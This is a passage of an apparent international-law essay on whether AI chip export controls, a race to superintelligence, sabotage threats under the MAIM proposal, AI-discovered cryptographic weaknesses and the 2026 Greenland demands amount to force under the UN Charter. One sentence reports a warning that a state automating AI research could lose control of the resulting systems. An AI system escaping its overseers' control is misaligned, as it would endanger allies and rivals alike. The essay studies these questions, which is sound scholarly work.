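The Definition is limited evidence, though, because it covers only the gravest illegal force. The word "armed" in it doesn't prove that every lesser use of force must also be armed. The German scholar Thomas Bruha argues that the word did end the debate on "economic aggression". Pobjie is more cautious and does not treat it as an agreement about Article 2(4).

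### The embargo on Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice considered economic pressure in the same 1986 judgment that dealt with the mining of Nicaragua's ports. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and declared a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these measures were an indirect form of intervention, but did not plead that they were a use of force. The court rejected even this lesser claim, holding that the measures did not breach the customary rule against intervention.

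Nicaragua had good facts for such a claim, since the United States was at the same time arming rebels against the Nicaraguan government. But the judges rejected the claim in one sentence, which covered only the measures before them. They didn't explain how their ruling fits the Friendly Relations Declaration, which forbids economic coercion and which they had used elsewhere in the judgment as evidence of customary law. A harsher or more plainly coercive measure could therefore still count as intervention, but the judges didn't say how much harsher it would have to be.

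Nicaragua did win on another ground, because the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with the United States. The Court held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to continue.

### How settled the rule is

Economic pressure is not force under Article 2(4), whatever its scale. It may still be prohibited intervention or violate a trade treaty.

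The first part of that rule is among the most settled points in this area, and according to Pobjie, scholars now support it overwhelmingly. Olivier Corten deliberately leaves the question open. Ian Brownlie thought in 1963 that the article could cover some force that isn't armed, but he very much doubted that it covered economic measures. A minority would judge sanctions by their effects, an argument that matters most for goods with few suppliers, such as advanced chips. The same disagreement arose in 1969 over whether economic pressure could void a treaty.

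Governments still disagree about whether economic pressure is unlawful intervention. In June 2024 Laos told the General Assembly that unilateral coercive measures, the usual UN term for sanctions that the Security Council has not ordered, were contrary to the Charter, according to the United Nations (2024) record of the meeting. Laos invoked the Charter in general, along with sovereignty and non-interference. Another speaker at the preceding meeting called the measures illegal and cited the Friendly Relations Declaration, the United Nations record shows. These arguments belong to the law on intervention, where the 1970 compromise had placed the question of economic pressure. The Court's brief 1986 ruling on that law still favours the state that imposes an embargo.

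## Withholding computing power: US export controls on AI chips

Advanced AI chips are hard to buy from other suppliers during an embargo, which weakens the usual argument that an embargo can't be force because its target can buy elsewhere. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the most advanced machines for making them. Since October 2022 the United States has used its leverage over this supply chain to keep the best chips from China.

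### What the rules restrict

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) traces the US campaign to limit China's access to chip technology to 2018, when Washington started pressing the Netherlands not to sell ASML's top machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In October 2022 the United States shifted its focus to AI, because officials had noticed that models improved when companies trained them on more compute. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar controls on chipmaking tools.

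*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the American rules define restricted chips by their performance. Exporters need a licence for any chip above a performance threshold. The rules also cover chipmaking equipment and, since December 2024, the very fast memory that AI chips need.

The US export controls are an open attempt to hold an AI advantage over China, though not necessarily a decisive one. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes the purpose as an edge over China in the contest for "predominance in artificial intelligence".

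US export controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad may need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip plant does. TSMC therefore can't freely make advanced AI chips for Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, even if Huawei designed them and they would go straight from Taiwan to China. Separate controls cover re-exports, so a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips may need American permission to send them to another country.

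By late 2026 the United States had both tightened and loosened its controls. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip, and a January 2026 rule allowed licences case by case. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this could allow the sale of up to a million chips. But the Chinese government told the country's AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect China's own chip industry.

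Chinese companies had meanwhile found that they could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. A rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far less than that of State B's 100,000-chip cluster.

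### China's rare-earth controls

China has similar control over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, guidance systems and advanced chips. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. Under much broader rules that October, a foreign company in a third country would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese material, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports. These rules copied the American technique of regulating what foreigners do with a country's goods after export.

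China suspended the October rules a month later, after Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says that China has also suspended, until 27 January, a separate ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. General licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in force.

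If withholding AI chips were a use of force, it would be hard to explain why withholding the materials needed to make them was not. The government withholding chips and the government withholding materials would then each have unlawfully used force against the other.

### How large the gap is

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a larger ratio, roughly 16 to 1 in favour of the United States. The gap in production is wider still. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

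All estimates of China's total AI computing power are uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total at that time.

Researchers attribute much of the US lead in AI compute to the controls, but they tend not to quantify the share. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China "largely because of" the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the gap to a shortage of capital as well. AI Frontiers concludes that without the controls, SMIC would probably have become a close second to TSMC. That is a counterfactual judgement, but the mechanism is plausible, since SMIC would have bought ASML's machines if it could.

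The effect on Chinese AI models is much smaller. They are about six and a half months behind American ones, although 80,000 Hours reports that the gap in compute alone should put them about 13 months behind. Chinese companies make up for much of this gap through distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger ones.

### Batinga's argument

Batinga (2024), in *Reconciling the Global North-South Divide on the Use of Force*, argues that Western governments have undermined their own position on economic pressure. For decades they said that force meant armed force, so an embargo could never qualify, whatever its effects on people. Then, as they became worried about cyberattacks, the Tallinn Manual's experts said that a cyber operation should be judged as force by its consequences rather than the instrument used, and governments including Germany, Australia and Canada adopted the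 same approach. Batinga sees no reason to treat sanctions differently.

Batinga's argument covers only sanctions that are both comprehensive, cutting off most of a country's trade, and extraterritorial, meaning they also penalise foreigners who trade with the target. Batinga accepts that a state may normally refuse to trade with another, and calls it premature to say that economic coercion in general is force.

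The main example is Iran, on which the United States reimposed sanctions of this kind in 2018. The European Union did not, and passed a law forbidding European companies to comply with the American ones. EU imports from Iran still fell by 92.8 per cent in 2019. Iran's economy shrank by 4.9 per cent in 2018 and 8.7 per cent in 2019, and the country struggled to import medicines. Batinga cites an estimate of between 13,000 and 25,000 excess deaths in the first half of 2020, as sanctions weakened hospitals trying to cope with Covid-19.

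The argument also depends on such sanctions being unlawful for some other reason, because presumptive legality is one of the Manual's factors. There is good evidence that they are. In 2021 the UN General Assembly voted 184 to 2 to condemn the American embargo on Cuba, and objected to its effects on other countries' sovereignty. Many European governments that impose sanctions of their own voted in favour.

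### The eight factors applied to chips

Of the eight factors, only state involvement clearly favours calling the chip controls force, since the US government writes and enforces them. Immediacy weighs against it, because the harm has built up over four years in which the two governments have repeatedly negotiated. The controls involve no intrusion into Chinese systems. Their military character is weak, because the Commerce Department runs them, even if some of the chips would have gone to an army. Measurability could support either side, since analysts can count chips fairly well but can only guess how many China would have had without the controls.

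The chip controls are much less severe than the sanctions on Iran. No Chinese patient dies because a laboratory lacks H200s, and the controls cause no physical damage in China. They also don't meet Batinga's condition that sanctions be comprehensive, because China can still buy food, fuel, medicine and many less powerful chips. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming graphics cards, which were just under the legal limit, to use for AI.

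The remaining part of the severity factor concerns critical national interests. It applies strongly here because both governments treat AI as central to their power. But it can only add weight to other evidence that the export controls are a use of force, and there is very little such evidence.

Directness is harder to assess. An export ban on insulin is indirect because the patients' government can look for another seller, but a buyer of ASML's best machines has no other seller, so to that extent the shortage follows directly from the refusal. Whether the shortage weakens China's AI industry also depends on Chinese decisions. Companies can rent chips abroad, smuggle them or make do with fewer, and Beijing discouraged them from buying H200s. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be unused.

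Directness is also a problem for the original argument, because Batinga lists it among the factors but doesn't apply it to sanctions. For example, the sanctions on Iran have been blamed for early deaths from air pollution, on the reasoning that Iranians keep old cars longer and can't import equipment to clean the exhaust. The sanctions may well have contributed to those deaths, but a cyber operation with that many steps between the code and the victim would not count as force either.

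It is presumptively lawful for the United States to refuse to export its own chips. In Nicaragua's case, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to withhold trade in this way, absent a treaty to the contrary. The legality of the US rules on foreign-made chips is more doubtful. In a close precedent from 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that contained American parts or relied on American licences. The European Community said this was illegal.

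But if the United States exceeds its jurisdiction by telling a Malaysian company what to do with its chips, it wrongs Malaysia. China suffers the consequences, but the United States hasn't exercised authority over China or its territory. This weakens Batinga's use of the factor, because a wrong against one state doesn't show that another has suffered force. When another government adopts the controls as its own law, as the Dutch and the Japanese did, even the complaint about jurisdiction largely disappears.

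### A test made for cyber operations

A simpler reply to Batinga is that Rule 69 only compares cyber operations with acts that already count as force, and embargoes aren't among them. Even the presumptive legality factor is based on the same view, since the Manual's commentary lists mere economic pressure among the things that international law does not forbid as such.

The governments that adopted the test were also talking only about cyber operations. The American version is especially narrow, because it is based on the kind of physical harm a conventional weapon would do. It would be strange to read that as a concession that sanctions can be a use of force. Batinga admits that the effects-based approach has probably not become customary law even for cyber operations.

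This is enough to refute the argument as a statement of current law, but it doesn't explain why effects should matter for code and not for trade. The history also partly supports Batinga's complaint. Western lawyers found the wide reading more attractive during the oil embargo of 1973–74, when the West was short of oil. Two American scholars, Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein, argued in a leading journal at the time that economic coercion could violate Article 2(4). Claus Kress, a German scholar whom Batinga quotes, warned in 2019 that judging force by its effects would disturb a limit that Western states had defended since 1945 against the demands of developing countries.

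A better reason to treat hacking and embargoes differently is that a hacker takes away something the victim already has, whereas an embargo withholds something that belongs to the seller. This explains why even a monopolist may refuse to sell. It doesn't cover the case where a Malaysian company owns the chips and wants to sell them, but the United States threatens to punish it for selling. Batinga's argument is strongest in that case, and the defence of current law has to rest on how the United States stops the sale.

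### Refusing to sell and stopping the ship

Suppose the Malaysian company ignores the threat and loads the chips onto a freighter bound for Shanghai. If the United States fines the company, or bars it from buying American goods again, it has used economic pressure. If an American destroyer forces the ship to turn back, the United States has used armed force, even though China is short of the same chips in both cases.

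In a 2009 study of cyberattack, the US National Research Council tried to distinguish blockades from sanctions without relying on the use of warships. It argued that only a blockade stops other states that are willing to trade. Batinga points out that extraterritorial sanctions also stop willing traders, and compares them to the "pacific blockades" that navies used before 1945 to put pressure on a country without declaring war. The comparison exposes a flaw in the Council's reasoning. But pacific blockades became unlawful under the UN Charter because they used warships, so they are an awkward precedent for the view that the means don't matter.

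Lawyers are right to treat enforcing export controls with warships as more serious than enforcing them with sanctions. A company that defies a sanction risks its profits and its access to the American market, and its government can protest, pass a blocking law or sue. The captain of a cargo ship who defies a warship risks being shot at, and the ship's flag state may then send a naval escort, leading to a confrontation between the two navies. Article 2(4) exists largely to prevent that kind of confrontation.

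A single interception might fall below the minimum level of force that some scholars read into Article 2(4). A standing naval patrol that turned back every chip shipment would exceed that level and count as force, even if it let all other cargo through, and so would fighters that turned back cargo planes. But American officers who seized smuggled chips at an American port would only be enforcing the law on their own territory.

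### What trade law and the rule on intervention add

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban or ration exports to one another, and both the chip controls and China's rare-earth controls look like breaches. The main exception lets a member do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests, for instance during an emergency in international relations. China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, but even a win would be hard to enforce because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019, and a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing to it. Any breach would be of a trade agreement, with trade remedies.

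The rule against intervention is hard to apply to the chip controls. The United States has mostly not offered to lift them in exchange for a change in Chinese policy, because their purpose is to keep China behind. Without such a demand, China would have to argue that losing control over its AI policy is itself coercion. The Court's ruling on the Nicaragua embargo makes that difficult to argue when the United States has only refused to sell.

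China's own controls look more like coercion, because China uses them to bargain. When China suspended the October rules in 2025, the United States delayed a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). But governments routinely trade such concessions, and few would want a rule that made every hard bargain illegal.

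The countries in between may have a better claim of intervention than either. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia changed its policy and began to require permits for exporting the chips. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion of the controls could also face import restrictions. Malaysia has no right to American chips, so a threat to withhold them is probably lawful. A threat to block unrelated Malaysian goods unless Malaysia polices its trade with China comes closer to the coercion that the Friendly Relations Declaration forbids, though no court has found a similar measure to be intervention.

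### State B without its chips

Suppose now that B has the building, money and engineers for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but no chips. A and its allies make all the advanced chips in the world and refuse to sell them to B. B's own factories need years to catch up, and A gains a decisive AI advantage in the meantime. The size of the cluster is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

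A does not use force by refusing to sell chips to B. B may be worse off than in the case where A's malware burned out its chips, since there it had a cluster to rebuild and could buy replacements, but A has not damaged or disabled anything B owned. Batinga's argument doesn't support calling the refusal force, because B can still trade in everything else. Nor would it become force if A's president announced that the purpose was to dominate B permanently. A hostile purpose can make a borderline act look more like force, but a refusal to sell is clearly not force.

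The answer changes if A interferes with chips that B can get or already has. If a neutral country learned to make the chips and A's navy stopped a delivery to B, A would be using force. If A sold B the chips and later switched them off remotely, B would have the same arguable claim as when A's malware locked B's cluster. A state that wants to hold back a rival therefore runs much less legal risk by refusing to sell the chips in the first place.

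Without a breach of international law by A, B can't take countermeasures, let alone bomb A's chip plants. It can still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. If A's factories depend on B's gallium or rare earths, B may stop selling them, subject to any trade treaty. In December 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States, which many saw as retaliation for new American chip controls. If B had no such materials, it would have no comparable response.

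## Building superintelligence first and attacking no one

State A could also leave State B's cluster alone and work faster. Suppose A hands its AI research over to AI systems, running on its own chips in its own territory. Each generation designs a better one, and within a year A has superintelligence while B is still training its next model. A has not damaged B's machines, corrupted its data or restricted what it can buy, but B may have lost the power to refuse A's demands.

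### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM, their proposed regime of threatened sabotage, to prevent a state from gaining a decisive advantage by building superintelligence first. A rival state would start with milder measures, such as covert interference with training runs, and could escalate to physically damaging data centres if the work continued.

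MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act before anyone has attacked, which is much harder to reconcile with the UN Charter than MAD's threat of retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of MAIM by arguing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Some of those critics, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had called threats to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words describe the bid for dominance, and that the RAND authors mistake self-defence for aggression because the saboteur is only trying to preserve a balance of power. They add that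 no state could rely on a rival's assurances, and that Russia, for example, would not be comforted by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

The UN Charter doesn't use the phrase "act of war", which comes from a time when states could lawfully go to war. On the majority view, an attempt to build superintelligence first would justify a military response today only if it were an armed attack.

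Calling the bid unilateral does not help show that it is a use of force, since nearly every arms programme is unilateral. "Coercive" has a legal meaning, but it better fits the sabotage threat, in which a state demands that its rival stop work and threatens to wreck a data centre if it refuses. State A, which is building superintelligence, has made no demand of its rival, B. B could argue that A's lead will eventually take away B's control over its own affairs, but that depends on what A does with the lead.

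Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a state that automates AI research might lose control of the result, endangering its allies as well as its enemies. This risk may give B a better complaint. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice recognised that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. But nobody has established that a similar duty covers runaway AI, and a breach would entitle B to take countermeasures, not to use force.

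### The freedom to arm

The International Court of Justice came close to answering this question in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively, and treated this as proof of aggressive intent. The court called the complaint irrelevant because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and said this was true of all states without exception.

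A could rely on this passage even if superintelligence isn't an armament. If a state may build as many missiles as it likes, it presumably doesn't need permission to build a technology that also has peaceful uses. B might reply that Nicaragua could not have dominated the world with any number of tanks. But when the Court ruled in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy any other country, and the Court made no exception for them.

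Ten years later the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion, requested by the UN General Assembly, on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Such an opinion is not binding but carries great authority. Some states cited the Nicaragua passage and the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 to argue that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. Others answered that the Nicaragua passage concerned possessing weapons, not using them. The Court didn't need to settle this argument, because the nuclear powers did not dispute that international law restricted them.

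In 1996 the International Court of Justice observed that a weapon becomes illegal because states prohibit it, and that no weapon needs specific authorisation. Governments had outlawed weapons of mass destruction through separate treaties, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states even to develop biological weapons. The court found no comparable general ban on nuclear weapons, and no treaty of this kind covers superintelligence today.

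Some lawyers think this freedom is too wide. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law should do much more to regulate how states prepare for war, including how they develop military AI. Lubin accepts that some preparations may already be unlawful. Massing ammunition along a border may be a threat of force, and hiding malware in another state's networks may violate its sovereignty. But Lubin's examples under the Charter don't include developing a weapon at home. The international crime of aggression extends to planning and preparation, but Lubin thinks its threshold is too high to cover most military preparations.

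### Possession, deterrence and threats

Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force, so B could argue that A's superintelligence is a standing threat. Some states made this argument about nuclear weapons in 1996. The Court accepted that possessing them may imply a readiness to use them, and that deterrence works only if that readiness is credible. But it held that a threat is lawful or unlawful depending on whether the threatened force would be, so a state may warn that it will use force in lawful self-defence.

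A passes this test as long as it signals nothing beyond an intention to defend itself. B also has less reason to infer a hostile purpose from the AI than from a nuclear warhead, because the AI could also design medicines or missile defences, while a warhead is useful for little except destruction or the threat of it. If A announced that it would use its AI to take one of B's provinces by force, the announcement would violate Article 2(4), even though building the AI did not.

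MAIM is harder to defend legally under the same test. The Court considered it illegal, for example, to threaten force to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". If B warned that it would bomb A's data centres unless A stopped automating its AI research, that would be very close to the Court's example. B could defend the warning only by showing that the bombing would be lawful self-defence. If B threatened only to corrupt A's data, it would probably not be threatening force, though it might be committing a prohibited intervention.

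### Self-defence against a state that is only ahead

In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen doubted that China's AI development could justify self-defence. They were discussing AI development in general, so their conclusion does not quite cover a deliberate attempt to gain a monopoly.

B's best argument for striking first is that it will not get another chance to defend itself. Some lawyers judge whether an attack is imminent by the victim's remaining opportunities to act, so a state may strike first if this is its last chance. If superintelligence would let A neutralise B's nuclear deterrent, B would have to act before A's missiles are ready. But under this doctrine, the attacker must already have committed itself to attacking. A has only acquired the means to attack and may never use them.

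B would also struggle to identify its last chance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe one another's progress towards superintelligence as reliably as MAIM requires. There may also be no clear threshold to observe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that supremacy depends on the gap between the rivals' capabilities, so reaching superintelligence a week early would not automatically bring it.

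Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable line at the point where a huge fleet of AIs begins to design the next generation without human help. They write that most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which leaves rivals plenty of time to intervene. This is a reasonable defence of the strategy, but it weakens the legal case for using force. If B has months, it can negotiate, go to the Security Council or speed up its own research, so it does not yet need to use force.

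It is also uncertain whether A's lead would put B at its mercy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI will end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker could not test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise the movements of its weapons and disconnect their controls from outside networks. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders may attack because they believe a rival is about to escape deterrence, even if they are wrong. A war may well start that way, but a sincere but mistaken fear would not make it lawful, because the Court described the requirement of necessity as strict and objective in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment.

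### What it would take to change the law

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt as governments grasp the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The history of nuclear weapons gives their prediction only limited support. Governments changed their strategic thinking enormously as they learned to live with mutual assured destruction, but they did not come to treat building or possessing a bomb as a use of force against countries that lacked one. They restricted nuclear weapons through treaties, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and mostly tolerated the arsenals that already existed.

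Secret sabotage would not change customary law, which depends on what states accept as law as well as on what they do. In Nicaragua's case, American politicians had given ideological reasons for opposing the Nicaraguan government, but the United States never turned these into a legal argument. The International Court of Justice refused to treat them as one, because it could not attribute to states legal views that they had not expressed. A state that sabotages a rival anonymously asserts no legal right to do so, and gives other states no legal claim to accept or reject, even if anonymous sabotage can deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja say of MAIM.

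Governments would have to say publicly that a bid for an AI monopoly is an armed attack, or at least that it justifies force. A state that struck a rival's project could make this argument in the report that Article 51 requires it to send to the Security Council. Most other governments would then have to agree, or stay silent when they could be expected to object. The Security Council unanimously condemned an earlier preventive strike, Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel justified by claiming that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons.

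The leading AI powers have little reason to try again. If the United States declared that a race to superintelligence was an armed attack, it would give China grounds to bomb American laboratories, and the reverse is also true. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND (2026) doubts that either government sees the contest this way. He writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Countries with no prospect of building superintelligence would benefit more from a new rule, but it would have little effect unless the leading powers accepted it.

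### Broken ciphers: holding, spying and destroying

A recent discovery shows how a state might hold a dangerous capability without using it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to a Greek translation of the statement in ToThemaOnline's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου*, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

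Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the two companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that they have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. The secrecy was a choice, since Anthropic had published two earlier cryptographic attacks in full in July, after sharing one of them with the designers of the affected system (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*).

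Nobody uses force by finding or keeping such a method. The researchers did mathematics on their companies' own computers, which would not have been a use of force even if they had worked for the Pentagon. No general rule of international law obliges the United States to share what it knows. Britain responded by urging companies to replace vulnerable encryption, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was no need for alarm. But Britain is a close American ally, so its calm response is weak evidence of how Russia or China would react.

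If the United States obtained the method and used it to read a rival's messages, that would be espionage. The US National Security Agency says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Lawyers dispute whether breaking into foreign computers to copy data violates sovereignty, but copying data is not force. Decrypting it later on a computer in the United States is even harder to challenge, because it has no effect abroad.

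Cryptography also lets machines check that a software update is genuine. If A could defeat that check, it might send B's cluster a forged update that disabled the cooling and burned out the chips. Like Stuxnet, this would be a use of force because it would cause physical damage. If A used the forged update only to hide malware for a future war, it might violate B's sovereignty, but it would not use force until the malware did damage.

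Whether an act counts as force doesn't depend on its strategic value. A might gain more from reading all of B's military communications for a year than from destroying B's computing cluster, but only the destruction would be a use of force.

### Promises of restraint

A may still want to reassure B, because a frightened rival might attack whether or not the law allows it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", meaning using powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival. It could make public pledges, or have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how their AI models behave. More ambitiously, it could offer "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible for it.

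They admit that such promises are hard to believe. A penalty that looks ruinous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Leaders also change, and even well-meaning ones might reconsider once they could dominate other countries. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. But rivals wouldn't need complete confidence. If they doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, or expected to catch up eventually, a modest reassurance could be enough to prevent a war.

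Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but he relies mainly on resilience, for instance by dispersing and hardening data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience as a way to deter conflict without holding back American technology.

Article 2(4) already requires part of this restraint, and it binds A however powerful A becomes. If states promised not to bomb each other's AI projects, they would largely be repeating that rule, though a wider promise could also cover sabotage that falls short of force. A has no general duty to slow down, share its technology, admit inspectors or give up capabilities that its rivals fear, unless it agrees to one.

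A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the Court held that France had done so by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. Such a statement is binding only if the state intended to be bound, so a vague statement of peaceful purposes would not be enough.

The nuclear powers have used both methods. As the International Court of Justice recounts, all five recognised nuclear states made unilateral statements in 1995 promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All but China excluded cases where a non-nuclear state attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power. The five had already made a similar promise to Latin American countries in a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and several had also attached reservations to it. When they made these promises, each still faced other nuclear powers. A state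 with an AI monopoly would face no comparable rival, so B would do better to seek a binding promise before A pulls ahead.

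## Demands backed by superior power: Greenland in January 2026

A state far ahead of its rivals may be able to get what it wants by demanding it, without attacking or sabotaging anyone. Article 2(4) forbids threats as well as force, so the legality of such a demand depends largely on what the stronger state says or implies will happen if the other state refuses. The American campaign for Greenland in January 2026 is a useful recent example, though it wasn't about AI. President Trump backed one demand with two kinds of pressure, tariffs and hints of military force, and lawyers treat them very differently.

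### The demand and the two threats

Greenland is a self-governing territory of about 56,000 people within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. AP's *Denmark's leaders are cautiously optimistic about Trump's announcement of a Greenland deal* (2026) reports that after returning to office in 2025, Trump called on Denmark to sell the island and refused to rule out taking it by force. The pressure increased after the American raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. According to Just Security, Trump promised to "do something on Greenland, whether they like it or not", and warned that if the easy way failed, the United States would do it "the hard way".

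Eight European states, including Denmark, said they were sending troops to Greenland. On 17 January Trump responded by announcing tariffs on all eight. According to *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the tariffs would start at 10 per cent on 1 February and rise to 25 per cent by 1 June if the eight had not backed an American purchase of the island.

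Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said "I won't use force". He still insisted on getting the island, and told the Europeans they could say no "and we will remember". He withdrew the tariff threat the same day, after meeting NATO's secretary general and announcing the framework of a deal. Semafor's *Trump lashes out at NATO, still wants Greenland* (2026) reports that in July he again called for annexation and threatened to pull American troops out of Europe.

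The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on 22 September. It lets the United States build bases at two new sites and expand its existing one, and gives it a say over sensitive foreign investments. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) reports that the agreement has no expiry date and that no party can change it alone. Greenland's parliament approved it with 16 votes in favour and seven abstentions, and Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. Denmark keeps sovereignty over Greenland. Trump has nevertheless said that the United States now "owns" Greenland, according to *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US* (Hindustan Times).

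### When words become a threat of force

Under Rule 70 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation or a threat to carry one out is an unlawful threat of force if the threatened action would itself be an unlawful use of force. Any doubt about what counts as force therefore also applies to threats. A state that threatens to burn out a rival's chips breaches Article 2(4). If it threatens only to lock them, whether it breaches the article depends on whether a lockout counts as force, which governments haven't settled.

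The Manual's experts thought that a threat has to communicate something, though it can do so by implication. In their example, a state builds up the means for massive cyber attacks on another state at a time of high tension. They did not consider the buildup itself a threat, but thought it would be a threat for the state's leader to announce that it will use those means against the other state, even if the announcement comes with conditions.

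The most useful ruling on threats comes from *Guyana v. Suriname*, an arbitration over the two countries' maritime boundary. In June 2000 a rig was preparing to drill for oil under a Guyanese licence in waters that both countries claimed. Sailors on two Surinamese patrol boats ordered the rig's crew to leave within twelve hours, or "the consequences will be yours", and the crew left. Nobody fired a shot or mentioned a weapon, and one of the boats' commanders later said he had no instructions to use force.

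Suriname argued that it was only policing its own waters. In its 2007 award, the tribunal accepted that a state may use necessary and reasonable force to enforce its laws at sea, but thought that this order looked more like a threat of military action. It held that Suriname had breached the UN Charter but awarded Guyana no compensation.

So a threat can be quite vague. Lawyers still disagree about how much else it needs.

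In 1963, Ian Brownlie defined a threat of force as an express or implied promise to use force if another state rejects certain demands. The Tallinn experts dropped the requirement of a demand. Their view is more sensible, because a government that announces an invasion and asks for nothing has surely made a threat. The difference rarely matters when a powerful state is trying to get something, since the demand is then obvious.

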